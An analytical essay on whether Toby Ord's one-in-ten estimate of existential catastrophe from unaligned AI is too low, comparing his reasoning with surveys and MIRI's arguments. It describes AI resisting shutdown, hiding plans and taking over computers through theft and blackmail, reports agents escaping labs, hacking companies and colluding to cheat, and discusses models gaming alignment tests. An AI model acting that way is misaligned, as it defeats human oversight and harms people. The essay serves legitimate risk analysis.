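# Is Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI too low?

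## What Ord's one in ten means and how he reached it

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the chance is several times higher, and some put it above 90%.

Ord works at Oxford University and helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. His estimate comes from his book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, which includes a table of his best guesses at the chance that various risks will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gives about 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change,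 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. His total for all risks is 1 in 6, so AI makes up more than half of it.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. He and Ord have much the same disaster in mind but differ over how likely it is. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture from February 2024, Ord credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the scenario he had focused on in the book. Yudkowsky seems never to have criticized Ord's 1 in 10 specifically, so anyone who wants the objection has to piece it together from what he, Soares, Rob Bensinger and others of like mind (the pessimists, for short) say about AI risk in general and about other people's estimates of similar size.

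Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction and any collapse of civilisation or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which launching a deflection mission or stockpiling food could still have helped. Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but for Ord's estimate it means AI that outperforms humans in almost every task.

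### The two factors

Ord gave the plainest version of his reasoning to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He splits the question in two. How likely is it that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century? And if it does, how likely is it to lose control of its future? He puts the first factor at about 50% and the second at about 20%:

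0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the 50%, Ord relies on other people's forecasts. He told his interviewers that the typical AI expert sees roughly an even chance of AGI this century, that the public does too, and that this fits with his own knowledge of the field. In a book extract, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, who on average saw a 50% chance that by 2061 AI systems would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, that forecast means the chance should be some way past 50% by 2120, so even in 2020 one could have argued that Ord's 50% was low given his own evidence.

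The 20% rests more on judgement. Ord observes that humans, rather than other animals, decide what happens on Earth because of their mental abilities. Building something with greater abilities would put that position in doubt. This need not be fatal, since there are many ways people might hope to keep control. But the researchers working on these methods are finding the job much harder than they expected, and Ord calls them "the leading voices of concern". He therefore concludes that it is hard to put humanity's chance of getting through above 80%.

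In the extract Ord also explains why the job is hard, using the example of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it the most reward. Its designers would have to express human values as a reward function, the rule that fixes which acts and outcomes earn reward. Those values are too subtle to write down by hand, and nobody yet knows how to infer them in full from human behaviour, so any near-term attempt would produce a flawed copy. This may do little harm in a weak system, but a very capable one would have reason to resist being switched off, because it would collect little reward while off. For the same reason, it would have cause to gather resources and hide its plans until people could no longer resist it.

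Ord sketches one way such a system might take control. It hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money from their owners, and then pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things. He offers this story as a lower bound on what is possible. It supports the claim that a takeover could happen, but doesn't by itself favour 20% over 5% or 60%.

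Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out that 20% is a strong claim about a disaster that nobody would want and that people would have to bring on themselves. Ord partly agreed, since he would hope that nobody would finish building the system if the danger were obvious. But countries built nuclear arsenals for strategic reasons even though they knew what the weapons could do. He also expects the evidence to stay ambiguous, so that some developers will think the risk is 50% and others 2%, and those who think it is 2% will be the ones who go ahead.

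Two features of this reasoning matter to the disagreement with the pessimists. First, Ord roughly follows AI researchers on when AGI will arrive, but he thinks it is much more dangerous than they typically do. Half of the researchers in the 2016 survey gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction, so the typical answer was far below his 20%. Here he sides with the smaller group who work on alignment. Second, his argument mostly supports a lower bound on the risk. "It is hard to be more than 80% confident of survival" is a reason to think the risk is at least 20%, but it does much less to show that the risk isn't 40% or 70%.

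### What the number covers

Ord's 1 in 10 is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which need not mean extinction. He told Wiblin and colleagues, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He doubts that even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. It could keep them around and use them for its own purposes, which would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would no longer choose its future. His probability of extinction from AI must therefore be lower than 10%, perhaps a good deal lower. People often misread the 1 in 10 as a chance of extinction, and *Why is Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a forum question that contrasts Ord with MIRI, makes this mistake. Comparing the 10% with somebody else's chance that "everyone dies" understates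 how far apart the two people are.

Ord's one in ten, like all his estimates, assumes that people will respond to the risks. He expects that as AI grows more powerful, there will be near misses and other signs too plain to ignore, and that people will act on them. His estimate of total existential risk is 1 in 6, but if humanity went on mostly ignoring the risks, he would say about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out before it pulls the trigger.

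Ord did not estimate the risk from AI alone without a response from humanity, but his other figures allow a rough range. If the response cuts AI risk in the same proportion as total risk, the figure without it would be about 20%. If AI accounted for the whole gap between 1 in 6 and 1 in 3, the figure would be a little under 30%. So a reader who shares the rest of Ord's views but has no faith in humanity's response should put the risk at about 20% to 30%. That is substantially higher than Ord's 10%, but still much closer to it than to 90%.

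It is less clear what Ord counts as "unaligned AI". Michael Aird raised this problem in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), soon after the book came out. Most of Ord's discussion concerns an AI that seizes power in pursuit of its own goals. But AI might also cause a catastrophe by blundering while trying to follow instructions, by faithfully obeying a tyrant, by serving values that humanity would reject on reflection, or by destabilizing the balance between nuclear powers. Ord mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as further threats, and Aird could not tell whether the 10% includes them. If it doesn't, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than 10%. This matters less for a comparison with Yudkowsky, because both have in mind an AI that seizes power.

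Ord warns in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 3% to about 30%. Aird found this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. One reader replied that it may simply restate Ord's other caveat, that the numbers show the right order of magnitude, because an estimate off by more than half an order of magnitude (a factor of √10, or about 3.2) would round to a different power of ten. Aird also noted that the true risk could be a hundred times smaller than a high estimate but not a hundred times larger. For AI, the risk can be at most ten times Ord's figure, and the pessimists who say 90% or more are close to that limit.

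Ord said in the interview that if someone told him the risk was 2%, he would not think their numbers very different, since it takes little evidence to shift a person by a factor of five on so uncertain a question. Going from 2% to 10% means going from odds of 1:49 to 1:9, which takes evidence about five times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Going from 10% to 90% means going from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes evidence 81 times as likely. By this measure, pessimists who say 90% are much further from Ord than someone who says 2%.

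### What the two factors allow

Because the estimate is a product, neither factor can carry it very far alone. The table shows the total for different values of each.

| Chance that humanity builds AGI this century | Total if catastrophe then has a 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 100% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% | 81% | 90% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

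Being certain that AGI will arrive, while accepting Ord's view of what happens next, raises the total to 20%. Accepting his chance of AGI but treating catastrophe as certain once it is built raises the total to 50%. A total above 90% requires both factors to be above 90%, and 95% for each gives 90.25%. Critics who say 90% for the century must therefore reject both of Ord's numbers, and they differ from him more on the chance of catastrophe if AGI is built.

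The factors are not independent. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that if powerful AI arrives early, it will come "while we are least prepared". If he is right, evidence that AGI is near should raise the second factor as well as the first. A treaty against building such systems would lower the first factor, and it might also lower the second if it gave researchers more time to work on alignment.

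### Whether Ord has changed his mind

In the February 2024 lecture Ord revisited his main estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI he saw mixed changes and "no clear direction for the overall risk". Competition between the largest technology companies had made things worse, governments had begun to take notice, and the move to language models had both good and bad effects. He gave no new figures, saying that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. Rounding this coarse would hide a change from 10% to 15%, so the unchanged figure for AI is weaker evidence of a stable view than it may seem.

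In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Toby Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. Ord said "I'm not sure" and again gave no new number. He thought humanity had been lucky in the kind of AI it got, but he worried that companies would cut corners to win the race. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, from August 2026, he spoke of a 1% chance of extinction, but only to show how much is at stake even for someone who is 99% sure that all will be well, since 1% of everyone alive is about 80 million people. He seems not to have published a replacement for the 1 in 10.

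He has, however, published something close to a new first factor. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. That interval leaves a tenth of the probability beyond its far end, so he now gives roughly a 90% chance that such AI arrives within a century, where in 2020 he gave AGI 50%. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress, which is not quite the same as outperforming humans in almost every task. Still, it is the threshold that matters for a takeover, and the change is large. If he still held to 20% for the second factor, his total would now be about 18%. It would still be 10% only if he had lowered the second factor to about 11%.

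## The range of published estimates and Ord's place in it

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from under 0.01% to nearly 100%, so almost any estimate has others well above and below it. Many of them are also for something different from what Ord estimated, so simply ranking them together is misleading.

### Aird's database

In April 2020 Michael Aird published a spreadsheet of every estimate of existential risk he could find. He built it for the research group Convergence Analysis and last updated it in May 2023. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he explained that people in the field kept citing one informal 2008 conference survey that reportedly had only 13 participants. He expected them to rely on Ord's numbers in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

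Aird lists unconditional and conditional estimates on separate sheets. An unconditional estimate already allows for the chance that AGI never arrives, while a conditional one takes AGI, or something else, as given. Ord's 10% is on the first sheet and his 20% on the second. The two kinds of estimate can differ widely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave about 5% for AI causing an existential catastrophe by working against humans, but about 70% if AI's abilities were to jump suddenly, so quoting only the 70% would make him look more pessimistic than he is.

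These are the main AI entries from the unconditional sheet.

| Estimator | Year | What the figure measures | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| James Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, by one route | 100 years | 0.05% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 0.1–1% |
| 2008 conference (median) | 2008 | Human extinction from superintelligent AI | To 2100 | 5% |
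| AI researchers (median) | 2017 | Extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | None given | 5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery | 100 years | 0–10% |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | None given | About 5% |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | None given | About 10% |
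| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | About 10% |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | 5–30% |
| Jaan Tallinn | By 2021 | Existential catastrophe, perhaps only from AI | This century | 33–50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | 50% |

Five of the ten other rows are entirely below Ord's figure and only Tallinn's and Shlegeris's are entirely above it, which puts Ord slightly on the worried side of this group.

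Aird warns that the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked to each other, and that it is often hard to tell exactly what somebody was estimating. Some of the numbers are also very rough. Christiano said of his estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and added that he would give different numbers if asked again.

Fodor's figure is the lowest and the only one made in direct response to Ord. It is 200 times smaller than Ord's, though it leaves out misuse of AI and the dangers of competition between powerful AIs. Fodor told readers not to take his numbers very seriously, since he offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Shah, whose own figure was half of Ord's, replied in the comments, criticising some of Fodor's inputs and giving substantially higher estimates.

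Yudkowsky had no entry in May 2020, but he appears in *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* (2023), which the research group AI Impacts built largely on Aird's list. It puts his probability of AGI "killing literally everyone" at about 1, or near certainty, with no date. Soares is at 77% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from one class of advanced AI. Some high estimates come from outside MIRI's leadership. The researcher Andrew Critch gave 80% for humanity not surviving the next 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% for the race to build generative AI playing a central part in human extinction. Shlegeris's estimate had fallen to 25% by 2023, but it was for an "AI coup", which may not be the same event as in 2020.

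People often call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects several and notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It lists Yudkowsky at over 95%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. The figure for Yudkowsky omits a condition that he and Soares put in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it is at least as comparable to Ord's 20% as to his 10%.

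### Surveys and newer figures

Bensinger (2021), in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk to estimate two probabilities, and 44 answered. In his second question, which is closer to Ord's, he asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. This question covers any existential catastrophe of that kind, has no deadline and doesn't assume AGI. The median answer to his first question, about catastrophe from too little technical safety research, was 20%.

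The median answer to the second question among MIRI's respondents was 70%. Without them and the people who named no employer, the median was 26%. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, cautioned that respondents who knew his views might have leaned towards them.

The previous August, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had polled 135 researchers, many from the same organisations. The 75 who responded gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The question covered misuse as well as misalignment, so the answers should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since MIRI staff were about 2% of those who named an employer in the earlier survey and 19% in Bensinger's. The format may also have mattered, since Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities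 with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers seem more normal.

Older surveys of AI researchers at large found lower medians. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a survey a year earlier found a median of 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for existential catastrophe from humans failing to control AI. Different people answered the two questions, and many answers were near the boundary between 5% and 10%. Still, if the wording or the sample can double the median, a survey median of 5% is only weak evidence that Ord's 10% is too high.

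These estimates all predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and the questions in newer polls differ slightly from Ord's. In February 2026, 59 people working on existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Nine said 70% or more. The respondents were about to attend a summit on the subject, so few would have thought the danger negligible.

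Estimates from outside that circle are lower. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel of AI experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so the 10% is best compared with Ord's 20% for catastrophe given AGI. The comparison is rough because a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's people might leave humanity's long-term potential intact, and an AI could take control without killing that many.

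Some recent surveys define catastrophe too broadly to help in judging Ord's estimate of existential risk. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, for example, a catastrophe can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts surveyed put the chance of one by 2030 above 10% in 18 of 24 areas of risk.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". This is much more pessimistic than Ord's one in ten, which covers a full century and includes existential catastrophes other than extinction. At a constant 10% a decade, the risk over a century would be about 65%. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, since most of the danger may come in the years around AGI, but Hubinger's figure for the century can't be lower than his figure for the decade, which is already higher than Ord's for extinction.

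Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. They asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, with no deadline, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Ord's 10%, by contrast, assumes that people will respond to the danger. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had already heard or read a great deal about it, seven raised their estimate and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show much. Soares's case thus persuaded some people who already knew the arguments to raise their estimates, but a smaller share of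 them than of the newcomers.

### Is Ord or Yudkowsky the outlier?

Someone asked on LessWrong, a forum where many of the pessimists write, why Ord's estimate is so low. The main reply was that it isn't unusually low. The average in Bensinger's survey is closer to Ord's estimate than to MIRI's, so Ord isn't far from most of the people he talks to, and other writers who argue for particular numbers also give estimates well below Yudkowsky's.

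The reply is right, but only narrowly if distance is measured by the evidence needed to move someone from one estimate to another. The average answer to Bensinger's second question was 40%, and the average at MIRI was 80%. Going from Ord's 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, and so does going from 40% to 80%. Ord is closer than MIRI when medians are used, since going from 10% to the survey's 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9, and going from 30% to MIRI's 70% multiplies them by 5.4. Bensinger's survey also set no deadline, while Ord's 10% includes a 50% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Without a deadline, his figure would presumably be higher and closer to the survey's.

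The next table shows the gaps between some individual estimates, measured in the same way. The third column shows how many times as likely the evidence must be if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, to close each gap. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent clues, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming.

| From | To | Likelihood ratio | Two-to-one clues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
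| 0.05% (Fodor) | 10% | 222 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 81 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 95% | 171 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 99% | 891 | 9.8 |

In *The Precipice* Ord says that he and a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 are not so far apart, and he told his interviewers the same about a sceptic at 2%. By that standard a pessimist at 50% is not far from him either, because in terms of odds 50% is slightly closer to his estimate than 1 in 100 is. Shlegeris's 50% in 2020 was therefore no further from Ord's estimate than the top of Garfinkel's range. Yudkowsky's 95% is much further away. Fodor's estimate is further still, on the low side, and LeCun's 0.01% is even further, with odds about 1,100 times lower than Ord's.

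Ord's estimate is near the middle of the published range, whether the estimates are compared by rank or by odds. This would be stronger evidence for his number if the estimates were independent. If 44 people make estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two estimates with independent errors. Asking a thousand more people would hardly help.

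Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey's question and got a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published estimates. If so, their agreement adds almost nothing to what people had already written, and is an extreme case of roughly what Aird feared would happen among people.

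Human agreement is stronger evidence than that, because at least some of these people worked through the arguments. It shows that people who know the arguments commonly arrive at a figure near 10%, so the estimate isn't peculiar to Ord. But if the arguments share a mistake, as the pessimists think they do, most of the estimates will share it too. Social pressure could also hold the estimates down. A commenter on Bensinger's survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when they expected reputable people to say 10%. Aird doubted that this explained much, since earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

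Ord's estimate also limits how much weight he can give to Yudkowsky's view. If that view implies at least a 95% chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, someone whose overall estimate is 20% can give it at most a 21% chance of being right, and only if they assume there is no risk under any other view. A reader who gives Yudkowsky's view even a one in three chance should therefore have an overall estimate above Ord's 20%. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher in Aird's database, put about 10% on the problem being as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position suggests.

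### Does the size of the number change what to do?

Ord says that 1% and 10% might also have similar practical implications, since a risk of either size "would be a key global priority". One of the people who replied on LessWrong similarly argued that if astronomers gave an asteroid a 10% chance of hitting Earth in 2082, hardly anyone would call them optimists or want to ignore it.

This works for the question of whether to take the risk seriously, but less well for how much to give up to reduce it. Suppose a long delay in building AGI would halve the risk. The reduction would be half a percentage point for someone who puts the risk at 1%, five points for someone at 10%, and 45 points for someone at 90%. Now suppose the delay would itself bring a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, perhaps because enforcing it required a world government that turned into a permanent tyranny. The people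 at 10% and 90% should still accept the delay, but the person at 1% should not. If the delay carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, only the person at 90% should accept it. Two people with different estimates should disagree about the delay only if the risk it adds falls between the reductions they each expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares want development halted, which is easy to justify if the risk is 90% and a halt is possible. But a halt can also be justified at a lower risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race and cites numbers close to Ord's: Amodei's 10–25%, the 20% that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023, and a survey in which 38% of researchers put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome. One commenter on LessWrong also pointed out that the asteroid argument supports spending much more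 on alignment research, but is no argument against rules that would make AGI impossible to build.

A 10% estimate leaves open the choice between a halt and something milder. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can reasonably prefer more safety research and tighter regulation if they think a halt would fail or bring its own dangers. They would have to think a halt was close to hopeless, or nearly as dangerous as AGI, to prefer the same course at 90%.

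### Harford's criticism of p(doom)

The economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that such numbers help at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, a response to Hubinger's post, he asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Forecasters normally predict something measurable, set a deadline and check the result, but nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Harford adds that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

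One partial remedy is to forecast smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing various losses, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But a good record on small accidents may be weak evidence of accuracy about a takeover. If an AI system hides its plans, as in Ord's scenario, small disasters might give no warning of the large one.

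Harford also objects that even an accurate number can miss what matters. He describes a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. A bare p(doom) has the same defect. If one person says 10% and another says 90%, they may disagree about when AGI will come, whether it can be aligned, whether governments will step in, or merely what counts as doom. Ord's two factors at least separate the question of when AGI will come from the rest, and a critic can dispute either factor.

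## The case that both of Ord's factors are too low

### How soon AGI might come

Ord's 50% chance of AGI within a century looks much too low against the forecasts of 2026. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). Shane Legg, another founder, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Since AGI would have to arrive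 first, he must also think it more likely than not within ten years.

Ord had in mind AI that outperforms humans in almost every task, and none of these forecasts is for quite that. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. That test is very hard, but it leaves out physical work. Legg's Minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, and a superhuman AI researcher might be poor at everything else. People who run AI companies also have reasons to sound confident. But Ord's period runs to 2120, so even if Legg's milestone came ten years late, more than eighty years would remain to get from there to Ord's.

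The Forecasting Research Institute's panel sounds more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone closer to Ord's threshold. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record of predictions) said 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so they don't show how likely that is. Somebody who gave it a 50% chance this century and accepted the experts' median would put the chance by 2050 at 25%. The panel's dates are therefore compatible with Ord's 50%, and the case against that figure depends on the other forecasts and on Ord's own newer timelines.

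Correcting the first factor helps the pessimists' case less than one might expect, because it can at most double Ord's total, from 10% to 20%. Doubling the total multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 2.25. Reaching 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81, so correcting the second factor must multiply them by another 36.

Like Ord, Bensinger thinks AGI would be more dangerous if it came early. He thinks the work needed to survive it can be done, but could easily take more than 50 years. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), he says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, but would still call it the largest risk humanity faces if it was 50 years away.

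### Whether AI would far exceed human ability

Three texts set out most of the pessimists' case on the second factor. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) lists many obstacles to alignment, Bensinger's essay is an attempt to reduce the case to its basics, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents it to general readers. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that performed some world-saving task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he claims that nobody knows how to do even that well.

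The argument starts from the premise that human ability is not a natural stopping point. Evolution never selected brains for physics or mathematics, as Bensinger points out, and people can barely multiply two modest numbers in their heads. Engineers can optimise an AI for such work directly and run it on more hardware. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train one can run many copies. Any one of these advantages might carry AI well past people, so AI would stay near human level for long only if all of them fell short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

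Ord replied in his 2024 lecture that the human level is special for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. Training might bring them to that level quickly and then leave them there. He thought that if developers found new methods to go further, progress might return to a slower pace.

This has aged badly. Developers did turn to new methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, and progress seems to have sped up, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. According to the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares (So8res) and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026. That summer the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately gave up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind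 of mathematics he liked doing, as Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

Ord was right, though, that language models would not repeat what happened in Go. In 2023 Bensinger thought GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions, and more than three years later Hassabis still puts AGI two or three years off. Bensinger also quotes Soares's 2021 view that AI that was really good at programming would be "a hair’s breadth away from full AGI". Agents can now do hours of skilled programming, but full AGI has not immediately followed. AI has spent years in the human range, getting better at some things long before others. That gives people time to study it, though they may have much less once AI does most of the research on its successors.

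### Whether training produces the intended goals

Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour in training. The differences show up only in situations that training did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like sweet things and invented contraception. Some of the worst behaviour is also impossible to train against directly. Bensinger points out that developers can't give an AI real examples of AIs killing people to learn from, so they have to use flawed substitutes. An AI that understood its situation might also behave well in training whatever its goals were, because bad behaviour would get it modified.

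In 2024, Ord saw good news in how language models are trained. The game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote *The Precipice* had no information about human values, whereas language models had been trained on something like a trillion words, including novels and a great deal of academic ethics. He thought the challenge was now to make AI systems care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it. This is still true, and it removes one of his reasons for worry in 2020, that nobody could write human values down as a reward function.

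Language models' knowledge of ethics is a reason for Ord to lower his second factor, but it does much less to answer the pessimists. They always expected a powerful AI to understand people, but doubted whether it would share human values. As Bensinger puts it, a system doesn't need to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't need to be a cloud to model clouds.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism with Ord, criticised the comparison with evolution in his 2025 review of the book. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations, look for bad behaviour and change the training, whereas evolution was a process without foresight or any means of inspecting the results. This difference is important, but it helps only as far as the tests reveal what the model would do when the stakes are real.

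The evidence from current models is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), thinks most of them are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want. Yet he remains very worried about later systems. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. Both would produce the same scores, which illustrates the pessimists' problem.

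Yudkowsky and colleagues report that in May 2026 agents got loose inside OpenAI, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents make it hard to maintain that training reliably produces the behaviour developers intend. They don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, since a system without such goals would also cheat to complete an assigned task if its training had rewarded results with too little regard for methods.

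### Whether the wrong goals would be fatal

The next premise is that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reason to harm people, even if it doesn't hate them. Bensinger considers all the plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that runs a copy of a human brain. He thinks that carrying out one of these plans at random would very probably kill everyone. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.

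The weak point is that the argument treats the plan as chosen at random. Developers don't choose plans that way, and a model trained on human writing mostly produces plans that a person might have written. Bensinger answers that a system able to invent such a technology would be an alien optimiser that happened to be good at imitation. Nobody has built such a system, so this prediction could be wrong. But reinforcement learning makes it more plausible than it was when models only imitated text, because it rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

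Ord's strongest claim in 2024 was that the scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom "doesn’t directly apply" to language models, because they are not inherently agents. He expected people to build agents out of them, but he hoped that the first labs might make an aligned AGI that wasn't an agent and use it to help with safety, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents. Neither has happened, and companies now sell agents as ordinary products. His claim is therefore out of date, and the scenario from his book is relevant again.

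The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to doubt this premise for a more basic reason. When he talked to Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks his arguments from that time were among the first that occur to people and already have standard replies. The reply to this one is that a system that reliably finds ways to reach a result is dangerous whether or not it feels any desire for it. Gowers found the 2025 book better than he had expected, but he says he is far too uncertain to urge any particular view of the risk.

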